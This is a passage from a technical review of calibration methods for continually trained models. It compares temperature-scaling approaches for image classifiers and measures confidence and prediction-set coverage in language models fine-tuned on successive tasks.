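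| DATS | 8.8% (−2.3) | 7.6% (−1.3) | 11.8% (−2.7) |

RC and T-CIL greatly reduced average ECE but increased ECE on the latest task in all three benchmarks. Both methods lower confidence, so this increase means they lowered it too far. On Tiny-ImageNet, T-CIL's temperature was much higher than RC's, which gave it the lowest average ECE and by far the largest increase on the latest task.

A hospital might accept underconfidence in exchange for less overconfidence, because underconfidence sends correct answers to a human for review, while overconfidence lets wrong answers through without review. But the hospital would lose much of the benefit if it most needed the classifier for the newest diseases.

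### DATS: a temperature that depends on distance

Serra and Buettner therefore raise the temperature with distance from the current task. They compute the average features of every class from held-out images. Each class's distance *d* is one minus the cosine similarity between its average and that of the most similar class in the latest task. After rescaling, the distances run from 0 for the latest task's own classes to 1 for the most distant class. The temperature is then:

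T(d) = w d + T_base

T_base is the temperature for the latest task, and w controls how quickly the temperature rises for older tasks. DATS fits both by minimising the Brier score on a store of held-out images from all tasks. If T_base were 1.2 and w were 3.1, the latest task would get a temperature of 1.2 and the most distant class would get 4.3, the best temperatures in the two-class example.

The paper gives w a separate value for each class, and its fitting formula divides each class's logit by its own temperature. Dividing this way at test time could change the model's answers. For instance, logits of 5 and 4 with temperatures of 2 and 1 become 2.5 and 4, which reverses their order. The paper lists one accuracy for all methods on each benchmark, so at test time it presumably divides all of an image's logits by the same number.

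At test time, the program has no task labels. It assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average features, then selects classes, starting with the most common, until they cover at least 60% of the images. It averages the distances of the selected classes and uses the result to set one temperature for the whole test set.

The results in the table depend on this last step, because each test set contained images from only one task. DATS could therefore combine evidence from hundreds of images to estimate how old their task was. RC and T-CIL did not use the grouping, so the comparison favours DATS.

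A deployed model often receives old and new classes together. If half of a batch came from the latest task and half from the most distant class, the average distance would be 0.5 and every image would get a temperature of about 2.8. Confidence on the latest task would fall to 74%, nearly as low as with the single temperature of 3.1. Treating each image as its own batch would avoid the averaging, but the estimated class would often be wrong, since the CIFAR-100 model was only 45% accurate.

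The authors say that the classes found at test time may represent the task less reliably when the stream changes quickly. They don't report a test on shuffled images, which would show how much of DATS's advantage remains. So far, the results apply to images that arrive in batches mostly from one task, such as a clinic's scans of a single kind.

On two medical datasets, where the newest classes were also the rarest, the three methods had similar average ECE. For skin lesions, it was 14.3% with RC, 13.1% with T-CIL and 12.5% with DATS, and DATS varied by 2.7 points between seeds. The methods differed more on the latest task, where ECE for skin lesions rose by 14.8 points with RC and 9.6 with T-CIL but fell by 1.9 with DATS. For blood cells, it rose by 12.5 points with RC, 13.3 with T-CIL and 0.2 with DATS.

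DATS is also much faster than T-CIL. Calibration over all ten CIFAR-100 tasks took 24 seconds with RC, 54 with DATS and 511 with T-CIL.

### MT-CC: two temperatures, chosen for each image

MT-CC, introduced by Yun and colleagues in October 2026, chooses between two temperatures for each image, so it doesn't need batches that come from a single task. A small linear layer makes this choice using the gap between the top two classes, the total probability of the old classes and of the new ones, and the full list of probabilities. The layer is trained on half of a set of images altered by T-CIL, and the other half is used to fit the two temperatures.

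The training loss includes a penalty for any difference between average confidence and accuracy within each group. Without this penalty, ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 10.2% to 11.8%.

MT-CC had lower ECE than T-CIL's single temperature on every benchmark, though not always by much. ECE fell from 6.0% to 4.5% on CIFAR-100, from 19.0% to 15.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, and from 13.5% to 12.6% on ImageNet with 5,000 stored images. Using more than two groups didn't help. On a jointly trained model, the layer assigned every image to the same group and ECE stayed at 0.87%, so the benefit seems to come from differences that sequential training creates.

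The altered exemplars account for most of the improvement. When MT-CC used only unaltered new-task images, its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 16.0%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary temperature scaling, so its more flexible correction did little to make up for the missing data about old tasks.

One of their experiments seems to contradict the reasoning behind DATS. They supplied the true task of every image and fitted a separate temperature for each task, yet ECE was still 5.9%, barely below T-CIL's 6.0%. However, they fitted these temperatures on altered exemplars, which may not match each old task closely, and their ECE pools all classes seen so far, which can hide errors on single tasks. Knowing the task therefore helped little with this data and this measure, but it could still improve ECE measured separately for each task.

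DATS gives the latest task the lowest temperature, while MT-CC assigns most of that task's images, along with many old ones, to the group with the higher temperature. This may be because an old image mistaken for a new class produces much the same probabilities as a real new-task image, so MT-CC has to lower confidence on both. That could make the latest task underconfident without raising the pooled ECE. The paper compares MT-CC with T-CIL but not with DATS, and a comparison with DATS would need to report ECE on the latest task.

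### When the classes stay the same

T-CIL, DATS and MT-CC rely on the difference between old and new classes, a distinction that disappears in domain-incremental learning. If the animal classifier moves from photographs to paintings, every exemplar belongs to a class in the current task. T-CIL would push every exemplar towards the farthest class, which worked hardly better than new-task scaling on CIFAR-100. DATS would give a photograph and a painting of a cow the same distance, and MT-CC could no longer compare the probabilities of old and new classes. A developer could adapt T-CIL and DATS by labelling stored images with their domain, but none of the three papers tests this.

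RC needs no such change. On Li and colleagues' domain-incremental Atari benchmark, it lowered ER's ECE from 48.9% to 41.1% with temperature scaling, 13.8% with vector scaling and 13.5% with matrix scaling, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. Storing held-out images from each earlier domain is therefore the best-supported option for a model that keeps the same classes.

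## Measuring the same problem in language models fine-tuned in sequence

Developers also fine-tune language models on one task after another, such as legal questions and then medical ones. The measures described so far need some changes for these models, because they choose among tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of classes and often produce many tokens for one answer.

### From classes to tokens

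A language model chooses the next token by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. The usual training loss is again cross-entropy, which raises the correct token's logit and lowers the others. If a model first learns to answer "yes" or "no" and then trains on a task whose answers are numbers, the second task lowers the logits for "yes" and "no", much as training on photographs of cows lowers the logit for "cat". If both tasks use the letters A to D as answers, the possible answers stay the same, and the setting is closer to domain-incremental learning.

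The logit norm is much less useful over a whole vocabulary. If 100,000 logits have a standard deviation of 2, their centred norm is 632. If training then raises one token's logit from 10 to 15 above the average, its odds against every other token increase 148-fold, but the norm rises by only 0.1. For multiple-choice questions with four options, an evaluator can keep only the logits of the answer letters. The model then works like a four-class classifier, and the earlier measures apply.

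An answer of several tokens has no single confidence value. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so at 95% per token, a three-token answer gets 86% and a ten-token answer gets 60%. An answer's probability is also split among its different wordings. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, therefore generate ten candidate answers, group those that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities.

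The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prefer this method because it takes one pass and works with commercial services that hide token probabilities. But a stated "0.9" is text that the model has learned to produce. Fine-tuning can change it without changing the probabilities of the answer, so results for stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable.

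Comparing different tasks is risky with either kind. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest. An old task may be harder than the latest one, which is another reason to compare each task with its own earlier results.

### Prediction sets and coverage

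Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Coverage is the rate at which the sets actually contain the right answer. The evaluator runs *n* held-out questions through the model and computes a score for each, −ln p(right answer). For a 90% target, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The set for a new question includes every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

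With 19 held-out questions, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which belongs to the question with the second-lowest probability for its right answer. Suppose that probability is 20%. Every answer with at least 20% then enters the set. Here is one test question, whose right answer is B, before and after further fine-tuning that happens to double all its logits:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
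| A | 55% | 78% |
| B | 25% | 16% |
| C | 15% | 6% |
| D | 5% | 1% |

The model gives A the highest probability both times, so its accuracy has not changed. But the set used to contain both A and B, and now it contains only A, the wrong answer. If the same thing happens on 20 of 100 test questions, coverage falls from 90% to 70%. To fix this, the evaluator runs the 19 held-out questions through the new model. If the second-lowest probability is now 10%, that becomes the new threshold, and B returns to the set.

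The guarantee holds only if the held-out and test questions come from the same source and the model has not trained on the held-out ones. It also doesn't ensure that the sets are useful, since a set of all four answers always contains the right one.

### How far coverage fell

The experiments in *Continual Calibration* cover five models and eight task sequences. Seven sequences consist of classification or multiple-choice tasks, including two rotations through standard language-understanding tests (GLUE and SuperGLUE), shifts from general questions to law and to medicine, and exam subjects of increasing difficulty. The eighth moves to writing code, where the formal guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers trained on 10,000 examples per task and kept using thresholds fitted to an earlier version of the model, with a target of 90%. These are the average losses at the end of the seven sequences,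 in percentage points:

| Model | Coverage loss | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 21 | 8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18 | 6 |
| Llama-3 1B | 18 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 25 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 4 |

In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B on GLUE, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy fell by 3 points.

Only one run, Pythia 1.4B on GLUE, has published results for each task, and they are a reason for caution. The largest drop was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where coverage fell from 87% to 34%. This happened after the first task in the sequence, three steps before the model trained on MNLI, so forgetting a learned task can't explain it. On the first task itself, judging the sentiment of film reviews, coverage stayed near 90% except for one dip to 75%. At the end of the run, average coverage over the six tasks was 93%, above the target. Averaged over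 three seeds, however, the same model and sequence showed a loss of 15 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

This model was also close to guessing, so it could lose coverage but hardly any accuracy. Before fine-tuning, it scored 30% on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and 39% and 49% on two tasks with two possible answers. Its average accuracy over all six tasks started at 55% and stayed within 5 points of that throughout, so it can't have learned much from the training. Comparing its drop in coverage with its drop in accuracy therefore gives weak evidence, and the paper has no task-by-task figures for the larger models.

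The proposed mechanism is still plausible. As in the worked example, fine-tuning can shift all the probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. In the same GLUE run, the change in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in coverage changes, while the shift in the distribution of scores explained 89%. The 89% is high partly by definition, because coverage at a fixed threshold is one point on that distribution.

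Replay recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy than of the lost coverage. On the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, a replay buffer with 5% of the old data cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 to 1.7 points, but it only cut the coverage loss from 33.1 to 22.8 points. With nine other continual-learning methods, the coverage loss was between 22.9 and 30.2 points.

### Refreshing the threshold

The paper's remedy, calibration replay, stores 200 labelled examples from each task and keeps them out of training. After every round of fine-tuning, it scores all the stored examples with the current model and fits a new prediction-set threshold for each task. This resembles Replayed Calibration for image classifiers, which adjusts probabilities instead of a threshold.

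Average coverage loss over the seven sequences fell from 20.6 points to about 1.5, and coverage was typically within 2 points of the target. The researchers compared several ways of recalibrating on the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B:

| Recalibration | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold, from the latest task | 12.8 |
| A temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 |
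| A threshold for each task | 1.8 |

The single threshold from all tasks is set for 90% coverage over the mixture, so coverage can be above that on an easy task and below it on a hard one. Separate thresholds for each task avoid this, but the system must know which task each question belongs to.

A loss of 1.8 points with 200 examples is about what chance would produce, because the coverage that a fitted threshold achieves at that sample size has a standard deviation of about 2 points around the target. With 50 examples, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and the measured loss was 4.8. A developer who needs tighter control has to store more examples. With 1,000 per task, the loss was 0.6 points.

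Calibration replay needs little storage, though more than the paper suggests. The paper puts the buffer at less than 1% of the memory of ordinary experience replay. But with 10,000 training examples per task, an ordinary replay buffer that kept 1% of them would hold 100 examples of each task, half as many as calibration replay does.

The paper also doesn't report how large the sets became. On a task with two possible answers, the share of sets containing both must be at least coverage minus accuracy. A model with 49% accuracy therefore needs both answers in at least 41% of its sets to reach 90% coverage, and those sets don't rule out either answer. Refreshing the threshold also doesn't change the model's answers, so it can't recover any lost accuracy.

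### Stated confidence after two tasks

Zhang and colleagues study SDFT, a method in which the same model acts as both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt contains a correct worked answer, which ends with a stated confidence of 1.0. Training moves the student's output towards the teacher's, so the student learns to express as much certainty as a model that has been given the answer.

The alternative, CaOPD, changes only the stated confidence. For each training question, it samples eight answers from the student and counts how many are right. If six are right, it replaces the stated confidence with 0.75 in both the student's text and the teacher's example.

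The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tool use (choosing the right software function for a request) and then on chemistry questions. They tested it on chemistry and also trained models on chemistry alone:

| Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.9% | 89.7% | 58.7% |
| SDFT, chemistry only | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.6% |
| SDFT, tool use then chemistry | 46.2% | 96.8% | 51.3% |
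| CaOPD, chemistry only | 50.0% | 38.2% | 26.6% |
| CaOPD, tool use then chemistry | 48.6% | 43.8% | 12.6% |

After both tasks, CaOPD's ECE was about a quarter of SDFT's, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The result was similar on a second model, Olmo-3-7B, where CaOPD's ECE was 14.7% and SDFT's was 50.0%.

SDFT's result on chemistry, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "calibration forgetting", doesn't show what happened to calibration on the earlier task, because chemistry was the last one. Most of the error also didn't come from training in sequence. SDFT on chemistry alone had an ECE of 48.6%, and the original model was worse calibrated than both SDFT models.

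Training in the reverse order, again tested on the last task, gave smaller improvements. For Qwen3-8B, ECE on tool use was 25.3% with CaOPD and 35.2% with SDFT. For Olmo, it was 28.5% with CaOPD and 29.4% with SDFT. Every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 1/68, so the test probably had only 68 questions, too few to tell the two Olmo results apart. CaOPD also made Olmo underconfident on tool use, with 42.7% stated confidence and 67.6% accuracy.

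Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT stated an average confidence of 99.9% on tool use, and its right answers practically never got a higher number than its wrong ones. Lowering all these numbers to match the accuracy would reduce ECE, but a developer still couldn't use them to tell which answers to check.

Standard fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable on questions outside the training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures this with the Brier score of the stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised this score by 14.7 points, and the paper's method raised it by 9.1.

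### Questions the model used to get right

A confidence measure can perform well on average and still fail to detect forgetting. Wang and colleagues tested this with trivia questions on successive versions of language models saved during pretraining. They selected the questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong, then measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

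Reusing an earlier version's confidence for each question, without consulting the later versions, scored above 0.8 on this measure over all questions but exactly 0.5 on the questions where the versions differed. Confidence from grouped candidate answers did better but also dropped on those questions, for instance from 0.886 to 0.760 for Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!*.

These models were not trained on a sequence of tasks, but the test would suit models that were. The evaluator would save each model's answers and confidences just after each task, then later examine only the questions whose answers had changed from right to wrong. ECE on these questions needs careful interpretation, because selecting them this way guarantees that the later accuracy is zero.

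### Recency bias in the tokens

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured logit norms task by task in a generative language model, though several come close.

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring recency bias at the token level. They fine-tuned models that answer questions about images on sequences of tasks, one of which went from identifying bird species to counting objects to medical images. At each position in a set of ordinary captions, they recorded the probability of the most likely number token, then averaged the results. This average jumped after the counting task and fell after the medical one. Some captions turned into counts, such as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange."

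Scores on eight other benchmarks followed the same pattern. With all the model's weights trainable, they averaged 76.5% before the counting task, 62.7% after it and 73.9% after the medical task. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a temporary bias toward the latest task's kind of answer. Accuracy on bird species, the task learned just before counting, fell only from 90.7% to 89.2%. The researchers measured number tokens only in captions, but an evaluator could measure tokens typical of the latest task on an earlier task's test questions.

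*Diff Mining* (2026) reports that a single fine-tuning can produce such a preference even in unrelated text. After training on text about baking cakes, a model gave the token "cake" a higher logit than the original model did at 29,862 of 30,000 positions in web text. The average increase was 2.94, which multiplies the token's odds by about 19 against a token whose logit stayed the same.

Two older papers study language models with an added classification layer, a setup closer to the image classifiers. *Teamwork Is Not Always Good* (2023) suggests that bias comes from rising logits for new classes and shrinking logits for old ones. *Learn or Recall?* (2023) found much larger logits for new classes than for old ones, even though the new classes' weight vectors were not longer. Checking only weight norms would have missed the bias, as in the image experiments of Lin and colleagues.

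Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, studied a model's internal activations instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. A simple classifier trained on these activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. At some positions in the text, the activations were larger for more recent names. In a two-stage version of the experiment, the researchers matched early and late names on activation size, and separately on logit statistics such as the largest logit and the entropy. The classifier still did about as well at most positions, so the model must also represent recency in ways that neither activation size nor confidence captures.
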